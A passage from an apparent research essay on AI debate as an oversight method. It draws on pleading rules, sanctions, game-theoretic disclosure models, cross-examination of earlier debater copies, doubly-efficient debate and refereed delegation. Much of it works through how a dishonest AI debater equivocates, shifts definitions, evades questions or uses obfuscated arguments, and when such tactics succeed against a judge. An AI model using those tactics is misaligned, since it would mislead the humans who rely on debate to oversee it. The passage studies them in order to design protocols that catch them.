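Rule 11, which requires lawyers to inquire before they sign, used to counter this. A court could punish a baseless filing even after the party had withdrawn it. Since 1993, a party that receives its opponent's motion for sanctions has had 21 days to avoid that motion by withdrawing the filing. Suppose a party gains 10 from a baseless allegation that goes unchallenged, and the opponent challenges one in five. If each challenged allegation brings a sanction of 50, the party loses an average of 2 per allegation (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). If it can withdraw challenged allegations without penalty, it gains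 an average of 8.

Reasoning from incentives rather than a count of cases, Kobayashi and Parker predicted that the change might bring more lawsuits, more Rule 11 challenges and higher total costs, although its drafters wanted fewer disputes about sanctions. The drafters had good reason to change the old rule, under which lawyers sometimes kept a doubtful claim because dropping it looked like a confession. The original rule for AI debate has the same defect.

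The problem is that the 21 days begin with the challenge, so a party that waits to be caught can withdraw without penalty, just like one that finds its own mistake. A rule could instead penalize withdrawal only after a challenge. The baseless allegation would then still lose 2 on average, while a debater that noticed its own mistake before a challenge could correct it without penalty. This would not protect an honest debater that learns of its mistake only from its opponent, so the penalty for withdrawing after a challenge should be much smaller than the penalty for losing the debate.

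### When the debater picks its meaning

The time at which a party must choose matters even if the party never openly changes its claim. The following game is only an illustration. A dishonest debater makes a k-step argument containing an ambiguous term with k readings. Each reading makes a different step false and leaves the others true. The honest debater may attack one step, and wins if that step is false on the reading the dishonest debater adopts.

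The iceberg argument is the case where k is 2, since each meaning of "the iceberg" breaks one of its two steps.

If the dishonest debater picks its reading after the attack, it always survives, because it can pick a reading that breaks a different step. Under a sealed commitment, which fixes the reading before the attack but hides it until afterward, the honest debater has to guess which step to attack. The dishonest debater does best to choose its reading at random, since its opponent could exploit any pattern, and it then survives with probability 1 − 1/k. Under a disclosed commitment, the honest debater sees the reading before attacking, attacks the step that the reading breaks, and always wins.

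| Steps and readings | Reading chosen after the attack | Sealed commitment | Disclosed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the dishonest debater survives. In a ten-step argument, almost all the benefit comes from showing the claim to the opponent, and little comes from sealing it. A heavier penalty could compensate for keeping the claim from the opponent, but it would have to be more than k − 1 times the prize, or more than nine times for ten steps. A penalty that large would ruin an honest debater if the judge wrongly found that it had shifted its claim.

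Allowing more attacks also helps. Under a sealed commitment, an honest debater that can attack m of the k steps catches the false one with probability m/k. Patent challengers have this advantage because they can attack both validity and infringement. A debate that follows a single line of argument lacks it, so disclosure matters more there.

The game makes several optimistic assumptions. The disclosed reading has to be complete, because an ambiguous definition gives the dishonest debater a new set of readings. The honest debater has to recognise which step is false. If it does so only half the time, the dishonest debater survives half the time under disclosure, and 90% of the time under a sealed commitment with five steps. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater might never find the flaw. The judge must also be able to confirm that the attacked step is false. The game leaves out honest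 mistakes, so it cannot show how much disclosure hurts the honest side. An honest claim fixed early and in public is also easier for a dishonest critic to attack, because the critic has time to prepare.

### What strict rules cost

A party that knows its words will bind it chooses vaguer words. Lawyers did this in common-law pleading by using the general issue, and the timing game shows why the tactic works. A vague commitment leaves several readings open, which helps a dishonest debater more when the judge strictly enforces precise commitments.

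If a party cannot add theories later, it will also plead all of them at once. A party with five theories at 30% each wins 83% of the time if the court considers every one. Under free amendment, it would stop as soon as one succeeded, and the parties would argue about 2.8 theories on average. Without it, they must prepare for all five. But the opponent sees the whole list, which makes an ambush harder. In an AI debate with a few hundred characters per turn, however, a debater that lists five theories has no room to explain any of them.

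A third response is to spend too much before filing. Suppose a full investigation costs 10 and 80 of every 100 disputes settle soon after the complaint. If plaintiffs can amend, only the remaining 20 need to investigate, at a total cost of 200. If the first complaint is final, all 100 investigate before filing, at a total cost of 1,000. *The Valuation of a Dynamic Litigation Process* (Grenadier and Grenadier, 2023) treats stricter pleading as a rule that moves costs to the start of a case, though it may also clarify the likely trial result sooner.

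This objection is weaker in AI debate than in court. Having a model examine its case at length before its first turn costs much less than an hour of a human judge's time. If the judge's attention is the scarce resource, developers should want debaters to do more work before they commit.

### Claims that need the opponent's evidence

Strict rules do the most harm to an honest party whose opponent holds the evidence it needs. The US Supreme Court provided a test of this when it raised the standard for complaints in federal courts. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete. The customers could show that the companies had stayed out of each other's territory, but not that there was an agreement. Under the old standard, a judge dismissed a complaint only if no set of facts could support it. The Court replaced this with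 a requirement for enough facts to make the claim plausible, and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) applied the new standard to all federal civil cases. A plaintiff has to meet it before discovery begins.

Klerman notes that, because discovery is so expensive, the Court accepted that some good claims would fail. Hylton (2007) argues in *When Should a Case Be Dismissed?* that the standard should depend on how much evidence the law demands and on the cost of litigation. On that view, a demanding standard suits antitrust cases like *Twombly* better than simple contract disputes.

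Plaintiffs cannot count on defendants to volunteer the information they need. In Sobel's model (*An Analysis of Discovery Rules*, 1989), a defendant keeps its information private whenever disclosure is costly, and compulsory disclosure helps plaintiffs and reduces the number of trials. In a rival model by Steven Shavell, as Klerman describes it, nearly everyone who can prove their case does so without being asked, because silence looks bad. Sobel warns that most of his results depend on the details of his model. A dishonest debater can state a meaning in a few words but then loses the chance to choose another, so Sobel's prediction seems the better guide.

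Campos, Cotton and Li (2015), in *Deterrence Effects Under Twombly*, show how a stricter pleading standard can raise the total cost of litigation. In their model, a company decides whether to break the law, and a judge who knows only that someone was harmed decides whether the case can proceed. Suppose that harm always follows a violation and also occurs 10% of the time when the company behaves lawfully. If judges allow cases only when at least 20% of injured people have a valid claim, the company can break the law about 2.4% of the time without facing trial. If judges raise the threshold to 40%, it can do so about 6.3% of the time. People then suffer harm 15.6% of the time instead of 12.2%, so there are more potential lawsuits. The model assumes that trials never err and that companies calculate their chances closely, so it illustrates how incentives can change but doesn't estimate the actual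 effect of *Twombly*.

A debate protocol could have the same flaw if it required a critic to prove that a term was ambiguous before asking what it meant. Dishonest debaters could then equivocate more often without being asked what they meant.

Researchers disagree about what happened in the courts. Klerman summarises the main findings:

- The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found that defendants filed motions to dismiss in 6.2% of cases in 2009–2010, up from 4.0% in 2005–2006. Judges granted 75% of them, up from 66%, but the rise was statistically significant only for cases about financial instruments.
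- Jonah Gelbach argued that the parties had changed which cases they filed, fought and settled, so success rates would hide the effect. He estimated that the new standard hurt the plaintiff in at least 15% to 22% of the cases with a motion to dismiss, depending on the type of case.
- William Hubbard replied that this is only about 1% of all federal cases, since few involve such a motion. He compared cases filed before *Twombly* but decided before or after it, and found no change in the share dismissed.
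- Alexander Reinert read thousands of cases and found a substantial rise in dismissals, especially for individual plaintiffs. The cases that survived did no better than before, as they should have if judges were removing the weak ones.

Another study found the largest effects among people without lawyers. That may explain some of the disagreement, because lawyers already put more facts in their complaints than the old rule required. The freedom to amend probably softened the change too, because a strict standard does less damage when the party can repair a failed pleading. In the Federal Judicial Center's figures, the whole increase in dismissals came from those that let the plaintiff amend, while the share of motions that ended in dismissal without that chance fell from 45% to 40%.

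These studies all count outcomes, but none measures how many of the lost claims had merit or how companies changed their conduct, so the error costs remain unknown.

### Charging for amendments

Charging a fee for each amendment is a compromise between free amendment and a ban. It can separate honest from dishonest parties without anyone judging their motives, as long as they need amendments at different rates. Suppose arguing to the end instead of conceding at the start is worth 60 to either kind of debater. A dishonest debater expects to change its claim three times to survive, while an honest one makes a correction in every second debate. With a fee of 30, the dishonest debater would pay 90 to gain 60, so it does better to concede. The honest debater pays 15 on average and keeps 45. Any fee between 20 and 120 deters only the dishonest debater.

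| Amendments the dishonest debater needs | Amendments the honest debater needs | Fees that deter only the dishonest one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | Between 20 and 120 |
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 0, because it equivocates | 0.5 | None |

A fee works only if the dishonest debater gains less from each amendment than the honest one does. It fails when the subject is so hard that honest debaters often have to correct themselves, when honest models readily give up correct claims under pressure, or when dishonest debaters have more to gain. If lying successfully were worth 400, the fee would have to exceed 133 to deter it, but honest debaters would concede at any fee above 120. In the last row, the fee penalizes honest debaters. Equivocation involves no amendment, so developers would have to require a definition first and apply the fee to departures from it.

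A debater may also decide on each amendment as the need arises. If winning is worth 100 and its current argument has failed, a new theory with a 30% chance of winning is worth a fee of up to 30, and an honest correction that restores a 90% chance is worth up to 90. A fee of 50 therefore deters the new theory but not the correction. It would also deter an honest correction that has only a 30% chance of winning before a weak judge.

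Fees also change what the opponent does. If the opponent receives the fee, it gains by provoking amendments, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained already attacked trivial points of wording. Developers could avoid this by subtracting the fee from the debater's training reward and giving it to nobody. Avraham and Hubbard, two law professors, analyse procedure by the costs that one participant's choices impose on others. Their approach suggests that the fee should rise as the debate goes on, because an amendment in the first turn barely affects the opponent, while one in the last turn may waste the whole debate.

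Klerman describes a proposal by Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller for cases where a defendant calls a complaint implausible and the plaintiff says the missing facts are in the defendant's files. The judge would allow a limited search. If the plaintiff finds enough to repair her complaint, the defendant pays her costs for the dispute. If she does not, she pays the defendant's. A defendant who knows the files support the complaint then has a reason not to object, and a plaintiff who is only guessing has a reason not to search. A similar rule could apply when one debater asks another for clarification. The critic would be penalized if the answer left the argument sound, and the other debater would be penalized if it had to change its claim. A weak judge would have to decide which had happened, but that is often easier than deciding who is right overall.

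### Can a judge ignore what it has heard?

A bar on late claims deters parties only if they expect the judge to enforce it. *In re Saama Technologies Litigation* (Will, 2026) shows what enforcement requires of a judge. Suresh Katta alleged that the defendants had acted in bad faith over an earnout, a payment that depends on how a company performs after its sale. In June 2025 the defendants gave him a fuller version of an internal memo, and by October he believed that they had defrauded him. But he didn't ask to add a fraud claim until February 2026, three days before the last weekend before trial. His lawyer had admitted "waiting to pull the trigger on a fraud claim" for as long as possible.

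Judge Lori Will refused to allow the fraud claim because the defendants could no longer question Katta about whether he had relied on false statements, which a fraud claim requires. She still allowed the memos as evidence of motive, since they also bore on why the defendants had objected to the earnout. The Delaware Court of Chancery has no juries, so she would read the memos that supported the barred claim and then decide the rest of the case herself.

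An AI judge would have a stronger incentive to consider late arguments, because its only purpose is to reach the right answer. Suppose that surprise arguments in the last turn are sound 70% of the time. A judge considering only one debate would do better to use them. But if it always does, debaters will save arguments for the last turn, when no one can reply, and will have less reason to make sure they are sound. The judge would do better in the long run by ignoring late arguments, but in each debate it has a reason to make an exception.

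Binding a debater to its claims is therefore a different problem from binding a judge to its rule. Economists have found situations in which the judge does not need to be bound. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. The right decision depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one.

For example, suppose each fact has a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the request deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 1. If the listener always checks the same score and approves when it is at least one half, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the speaker choose which score to show, and approves when it is at least two thirds, she is wrong a sixth of the time.

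The listener also has no reason to break this rule. The speaker shows his higher score. If that is two thirds, the other score is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to two thirds, so the total reaches 1 half the time. The request is therefore more likely than not to deserve approval only when the higher score is above two thirds. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove more generally that when a speaker picks one statement from those available to him, the listener still wants to follow the best rule after hearing it. But a bar on late claims is meant to stop speakers from holding statements back for later, and the speaker in their model cannot gain by doing that.

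*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about a person who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a quarter of car sellers have a good inspection report and cars worth 80. Another quarter have a bad report and cars worth 20. The rest have no report, and their cars are worth 50 on average. Sellers with good reports show them and get 80. Those with bad reports say they have none, so the buyer pays 40 to everyone who shows no report, which is the average value of the cars in those two groups.

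Announcing her prices in advance does not help the buyer. She would like to pay 50 to sellers with no report and 20 to those with a bad one, but sellers with bad reports would hide them and collect 50. Since she cannot tell the two groups apart, her best announced price is also 40. Hart and colleagues show that commitment by the buyer adds nothing under fairly general conditions. One condition is that sellers tell the whole truth when they would gain nothing by hiding it. The result depends on this condition because such games often have several stable outcomes, as *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) explains. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) supports the same outcome on other grounds. However, advance commitment did help in an experiment with real people that Osun and Ozbay report in *Evidence Games*, which they attribute to people's dislike of lying.

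The car result applies best to debates about documents, where a debater can quote a passage or leave it out and the judge can check the quotation. It does not apply to what a debater means by "displacement", because no document proves that. *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, studies speakers who commit in advance to how their messages will depend on what they learn. The theory predicts that commitment makes messages more informative when the listener cannot verify them, and less informative when she can. When messages are verifiable, an uncommitted speaker reveals a good deal because silence looks suspicious, while a committed one can plan to stay silent. Laboratory subjects mostly responded in the predicted directions, though some revealed more than the theory predicted. Committing to a way of reporting differs from committing to a claim, but the result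 suggests that developers should concentrate on holding debaters to what they mean by their terms, and can rely more on the judge's suspicion of silence to get documents disclosed.

Full commitment by the judge also has risks. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds that a listener who is fully committed to a plan may do no better in the worst case than one who hears nothing, because the speakers can end up saying nothing useful. A listener who is only partly committed can sometimes prevent this. How such results carry over to AI debate is largely unknown, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the effect of strategic disclosure on debate as an open problem.

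Unlike Judge Will, developers can have a separate model enforce the rule by deleting barred arguments before the judge reads the transcript, much as a trial judge keeps evidence from a jury. The judge then doesn't have to disregard arguments it has already read. But the separate model still has to tell a new argument from a clarification of an old one, and if it deletes an honest clarification, the judge won't see that the debater had an answer.

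## How does questioning an earlier copy of a debater bind it?

A debater that knows which step of its argument is under attack can define its terms in whatever way protects that step. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent ask for definitions from a copy of the debater from before the attack. They call this cross-examination, although a court cannot question an earlier copy of a witness. A witness at a deposition usually knows what the dispute is about and has prepared with a lawyer, while the copy does not know how the debate continued.

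### The rule

Under the team's 2019 rules, both debaters simultaneously wrote arguments of two to four claims each, then objected to each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the last round decided the debate. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

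To cross-examine, a debater picked a claim, an objection or an earlier cross-examination answer that its opponent had written, and wrote a question of at most 200 characters. The question went to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text, and the copy replied in at most 200 characters. The debater could do this about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The question and answer then took the place of an argument in the transcript, labelled to show whose copy had answered. The judge did not see the rest of the questioning, so it took none of the judge's time.

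With a language model, developers can restore the copy by deleting the later messages and running the model again.

A dishonest debater gains little by answering at random, because the questioner can choose among ten answers from its copy. If the copy gives a damaging answer half the time, the chance that all ten answers avoid it is only 1 in 1,024. But a dishonest questioner can also choose among ten answers. If an honest model misspeaks in one answer out of twenty, ten answers will include at least one slip 40% of the time.

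One contradiction could decide the debate, because the team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater should therefore lose if the judge saw compelling evidence that it had lied or misled. The judge could also take as true any claim that both debaters accepted.

### What "between 5 and 10" meant

In the team's example of primes up to 10, the dishonest debater gets its false total of five by counting three primes up to 5 and claiming two more "between 5 and 10".

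Before objecting to anything, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". Under that definition the addition is valid, but the upper range contains only one prime. The honest debater objects to the count of two, and the judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10.

If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected to the addition. The dishonest debater loses under either definition because its opponent learns the definition before choosing a target. This makes it a disclosed commitment in the timing game.

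The dishonest debater can also give different answers at different times. Suppose its copy says the count excludes 5, but the dishonest debater says 5 was included all along once the honest debater attacks the count. The honest debater then shows the judge the copy's answer. Barnes and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because consistent answers leave the flaw in one place where the opponent can attack it, and inconsistent answers give the opponent a contradiction to show the judge.

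The iceberg argument works the same way. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step to the spill. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead. The copy has to answer before it knows which of these steps will decide the debate.

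The honest debater can also tell the judge that its opponent defined a word in a particular way and that the claim is false under that definition. It no longer has to explain that the opponent is using the word in two ways.

### Evasive answers and honest corrections

A dishonest debater may try to avoid the dilemma by never giving a definite answer. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to address any complaint the copy makes and, if it still refuses to answer, showing the judge that refusal. They also argue that a debater that won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to use the claim later, because its opponent can show the judge the refusal. If the copy won't say whether 5 lies "between 5 and 10", the debater can no longer use its claim about that range, and nothing then supports its total of five primes.

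This reply is convincing when the dishonest argument needs the evaded claim. It works less well against a debater that makes vague attacks and defends few claims of its own. An honest debater also has good reason to refuse some questions. For example, it should not answer yes or no when asked whether the iceberg's displacement increases, because the question is ambiguous. The judge therefore has to tell a fair refusal from an evasive one. One way is to expect the debater to say what detail the question lacks, as federal courts expect of a party that complains of a vague pleading. An honest debater can reply that the answer is yes for the ice alone and no for the ice and air together, which fits easily into 200 characters.

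Barnes and colleagues think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. They also worry that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse the debate until the judge cannot decide.

Honest corrections are a harder problem. A debater that changes its mind after a good objection will contradict its earlier copy, but it can resolve this by conceding the objection. Suppose instead that an honest debater miscounts, notices two rounds later and states the right figure. Its opponent can show the judge the copy's old answer, and a judge who has been looking for lies may treat the mistake as a lie. Courts let a witness explain why her affidavit differs from her deposition. The 2019 rules have no step for such an explanation, and AI debate probably needs one.

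### A commitment too large to write down

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle the yes-or-no questions in **PSPACE**, which are those a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. **NEXP** is the set of questions for which every true "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, even if the proof is so long that adding one character to the question can double its length. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe that it includes much more.

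Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. They explain this by returning to the long computation whose state is too large to write down.

Suppose a bank has ten million accounts and makes a billion transfers in a day. Both debaters know the opening balances and the transfers. The dishonest debater falsely claims that every account ends the day with exactly £100. To defend the claim by halving, it has to say what the balances were at the midpoint. It cannot list all ten million, so it gives a summary that fits many different sets of balances.

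One ordinary question is enough to deal with this in the first round. Running the transfers forward from the opening balances gives exactly one set of midpoint balances, while running them backward from the claimed closing balances gives a different set. The honest debater finds an account where the two sets differ, asks for its midpoint balance, and attacks whichever half of the day is inconsistent with the answer.

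After two or more rounds, the debate may have narrowed to a stretch in the middle of the day, with both ends now vague too. The dishonest debater can answer a question about one account however suits the half under attack and still have millions of other balances to adjust.

The honest debater can instead question a copy from the start of the debate about any account at any moment of the day. The copy doesn't know which part of the day the debate has narrowed to, so its answers cannot depend on that. Its most common answers to all possible questions together form a complete record of the day, although nobody writes it out. The record begins with the true opening balances and ends with false closing ones, so it must contain an impossible step somewhere.

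The honest debater now traces the mistake to a single transfer, as it would in the prime-counting debate. For example, £20 might move into account 12 while the record shows its balance rising by £50. To see the mistake, the judge needs only the transfer and the balances before and after it.

The dishonest debater might change one of those balances at the last moment to make the transfer look right. The honest debater then asks the original copy for the same balance, several times if necessary, and shows the judge the conflicting figure. Barnes and colleagues work with single binary digits (0 or 1) instead of balances. One of the two values must come up at least half the time, so a few tries will almost always produce it.

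Separate copies also help with the long proofs in NEXP. Suppose a short program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries by calculating whether any two of them share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but the colouring is too long for her to write out. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so they can avoid clashes reliably only by following a colouring that Alice chose beforehand.

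If no valid colouring exists, any colouring Alice has settled on gives some pair of neighbouring countries the same colour. Bob finds such a pair, asks a different copy of Alice about each country, and shows the judge that both answered "red". If he had to ask the same copy both questions, she could remember her first answer and choose a different colour for the second. If several valid colourings exist, an honest Alice's copies must all use the same one, or two truthful answers may clash.

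### Each debater has to predict the other

The bank record covers ten million accounts at a billion moments, so the honest debater cannot ask for all of it. It has to know what the copy would say and work out where its answers go wrong. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can do both, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so each knows everything the other knows. They also assume that if the dishonest debater would answer inconsistently, the honest one knows how often it would give each answer.

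A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post objected that identical players with different tasks may learn different things. If two copies of a person race to solve separate puzzles, each learns little about the other's puzzle. Another commenter replied that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained weights, for example as one model with two outputs. That might work, but nobody in the exchange showed that it would.

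The assumption matters much more for the theoretical result than for a short argument. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater does not need to predict what its opponent means by "displacement", because it can ask.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. It proposes also giving Bob tools to inspect the copy's internal workings, so that he could look for deception directly instead of relying only on the copy's answers. This would require tools that reliably detect deception inside a model, and building them is a large problem of its own.

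Prediction can also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but its opponent, also a copy, cannot predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they play different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper. If teammates choose at random and cannot signal secretly, they pick different moves two times in three. Barnes and colleagues suspected that games like this have no stable solution, in which case training might keep cycling between strategies instead of settling on honest ones.

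Another worry was that if judges punish every lie equally, a model gets no reward in training for becoming somewhat more honest, so it may never become completely honest.

### Substitutes for human debaters

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues devised two games to approximate it.

The first is **backtracking**, which returns the game to an earlier round when a debater asks about that round and gets an answer it didn't expect. The opponent confirms its answer, and the debate resumes from there, with the questioner free to make different moves. Suppose the honest debater attacked the count of primes because it thought "between" excluded 5, and its opponent now says 5 was included. The honest debater can go back and attack the addition instead.

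If a debate ends without further backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as making the other side commit to those answers in advance. In principle, the game could take exponentially long, and a losing debater could backtrack repeatedly to avoid defeat. The team relied on good faith to prevent this because it aimed only to imitate what AI debaters could do by copying.

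The other game uses **teams of two**. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. The debaters may write notes about what they mean, which both can read but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition to suit the argument, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed statement and gives his own definition. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both definitions, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If she guesses correctly, Alice's team wins. If Bob did change his definition, it should look suspiciously convenient next to his partner's.

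Barnes and colleagues had not tested this game, and readers soon found a serious flaw in it. If Bob and his partner give the same answer, Alice's partner can only guess and will be right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of winning the debate could therefore raise it to 50% by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing at once.

One reader proposed asking Bob and his partner the same yes-or-no question and giving Alice the win if their answers differed. This removes the guess, but Alice could choose an obscure, irrelevant question on which two honest people might well disagree. Bob and his partner could also protect themselves by always answering yes, although Alice might word her questions so that "yes" helped her case. AI copies could raise similar problems if a judge treated every difference between two answers as a lie.

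### Doubly-efficient debate

The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied honest debaters with a realistic amount of computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the honest debater does only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task. The honest side has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

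Their version of cross-examination lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, then decides who is right. If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself.

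Cross-examination saves the judge a great deal of reading. Suppose a task takes a million steps and uses a million memory cells. Without cross-examination, the judge would follow a halving debate through about twenty intermediate states and read every cell in each, about twenty million entries in total. With it, the judge reads only a handful of entries. Alice's disclosed commitment is also much fuller than the 2019 debaters' was, because her entire argument is on the record before Bob attacks.

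Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human judgments that vary. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to combine the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice says that 75% of human raters would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Alice then decided whether to leave that study out, she could always pick the outcome that suited her.

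The debaters therefore make a random choice together. Bob asks a copy of Alice for a number between 0 and 1, and Alice asks a copy of Bob for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the copies answer 0.62 and 0.55, the total is 1.17, which gives 0.17. This is below 0.75, so they treat the study as flawed. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. The copies act as sealed commitments, which suit this purpose because nobody needs to attack the number itself.

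If Bob thinks the 75% figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks human raters about the study. Alice wins if the share of raters who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins. When judgments vary, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and following the majority makes the result more reliable. If each debate is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

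The work required depends on how much small changes in human judgment affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of reaching the final conclusion changes by at most K points. A conclusion that requires a "yes" on each of 1,000 separate questions has a K of about 1,000. If raters say "yes" to each question 99.9% of the time, they say "yes" to all 1,000 only 37% of the time.

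The number of human judgments grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. It is therefore a poor fit for long chains of reasoning in which every step must be correct. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human judgments to settle one disputed step. A version designed for practical use might need far fewer, but the guarantee is only that the number does not grow with the length of the task.

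Several other assumptions limit the result. The debaters must predict human judgments very accurately. A person must in principle be able to check the whole argument by reading it very carefully, which rules out problems like the map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when human raters are systematically wrong about some questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a dishonest debater can again use an obfuscated argument.

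The proofs also treat every entry in the transcript as a 0 or a 1, so nobody can argue about what an entry means. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a phrase such as "the displacement of the iceberg". In these proofs, cross-examination shortens the judge's reading and keeps the random choices fair. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the term in a similar way, for a game in which one debater performs a computation and the other points to a single wrong step. It proves that the judge needs to inspect at most a small number of bits, which rises by only a fixed amount each time the size of the problem doubles. This limits the judge's workload but does not address equivocation. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater that stays truthful and consistent can still choose which true claims to present.

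### No published test with language models

Nobody appears to have published a test in which language models debate and an earlier copy of a debater can be questioned. Barnes and colleagues wrote that questioning an earlier copy seemed to help in practice and gave several promising examples, but they did not count how often it worked. Conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list experiments with language models as future work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the method as erasing an opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. The early experiments that paper discusses mostly study a different problem, in which the judge must answer questions about a text while seeing only short quotations from it.

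Recent experiments have used simpler formats. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and had both write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Elasky and colleagues left out questions from the judge after preliminary trials showed no significant effect on accuracy. Removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference, since the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit. Cross-examination might therefore add little on tasks like theirs, but they used programming problems and logic puzzles, which leave little room for equivocation.

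Some experiments use the term "cross-examination" for something else. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) covers 426 debates with turns given that label, in which a model writes a five-sentence speech after seeing the whole debate so far. The model therefore has the information that the earlier-copy rule is meant to hide from it.

The nearest evidence comes from outside debate. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, gave 26 models the same tasks surrounded by different text that should not have affected the answers. Across six benchmarks, answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. This is encouraging because it suggests that copies with different contexts may disagree more often when an answer is wrong. However, the models were not trying to defend false answers. A debater trained to win might learn to give every questioner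 the same false account, and the honest debater would then have to find the flaw in it.

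## Which debate protocols fix claims by their structure, and what escapes them?

Cross-examination commits a debater to claims through questioning. Other protocols do this through the order of moves, requiring a debater to state its claims before anyone decides which to test. The commitment can be exact for computer programs, because a machine can record precisely what a program did. Arguments in words are harder to pin down. Some false arguments also win without changing, because nobody can find the flaw in them.

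### Two machines and a referee

Suppose a small company's computer is too weak to run a long program, so the company pays two data centres to each run it, and they return different answers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how the company can still find the right answer, as long as at least one data centre is honest. In this method, called refereed delegation, the company acts as the referee.

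A program moves through a series of states, where a state is everything in the machine's memory after a step. If two machines start in the same state and finish in different ones, there is a first step after which their states differ. The referee looks for that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it.

Suppose the program has 1,024 steps. Machine A is honest, and machine B goes wrong at step 700. The referee first asks both machines for a short fingerprint of their state after step 512. The fingerprints match, so the first disagreement comes later. They differ after step 768, so the first disagreement is between steps 512 and 768. The referee then compares the states after steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After ten halvings of the range, it knows that the states match after step 699 and differ after step 700. It reruns step 700 and finds that B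 got it wrong.

B can also send a false fingerprint during the search, for example for step 512, but this only moves the search to an earlier part of the run. The referee always keeps a stretch where the machines' fingerprints match at the start and differ at the end. That stretch shrinks to a single step, which at least one machine must have got wrong. A gets every step right, so the error is B's.

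### Why a machine cannot switch states later

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure calculates from a file of any size. One common procedure, SHA-256, produces 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, though finding such a pair by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

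If B could find two states with the same hash, it could agree with A about the hash after step 699 and then show the referee the other state, from which step 700 does lead to B's result. The difficulty of finding two such states rules out this equivocation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a longer account of the method, shows that any hash procedure that makes such pairs hard to find will work.

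The referee can rerun a step without the whole state. The machines can build a Merkle tree by dividing their memory into pieces, hashing each piece, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. With 1,024 pieces, a machine can prove that one piece belongs to the state by sending that piece and ten hashes.

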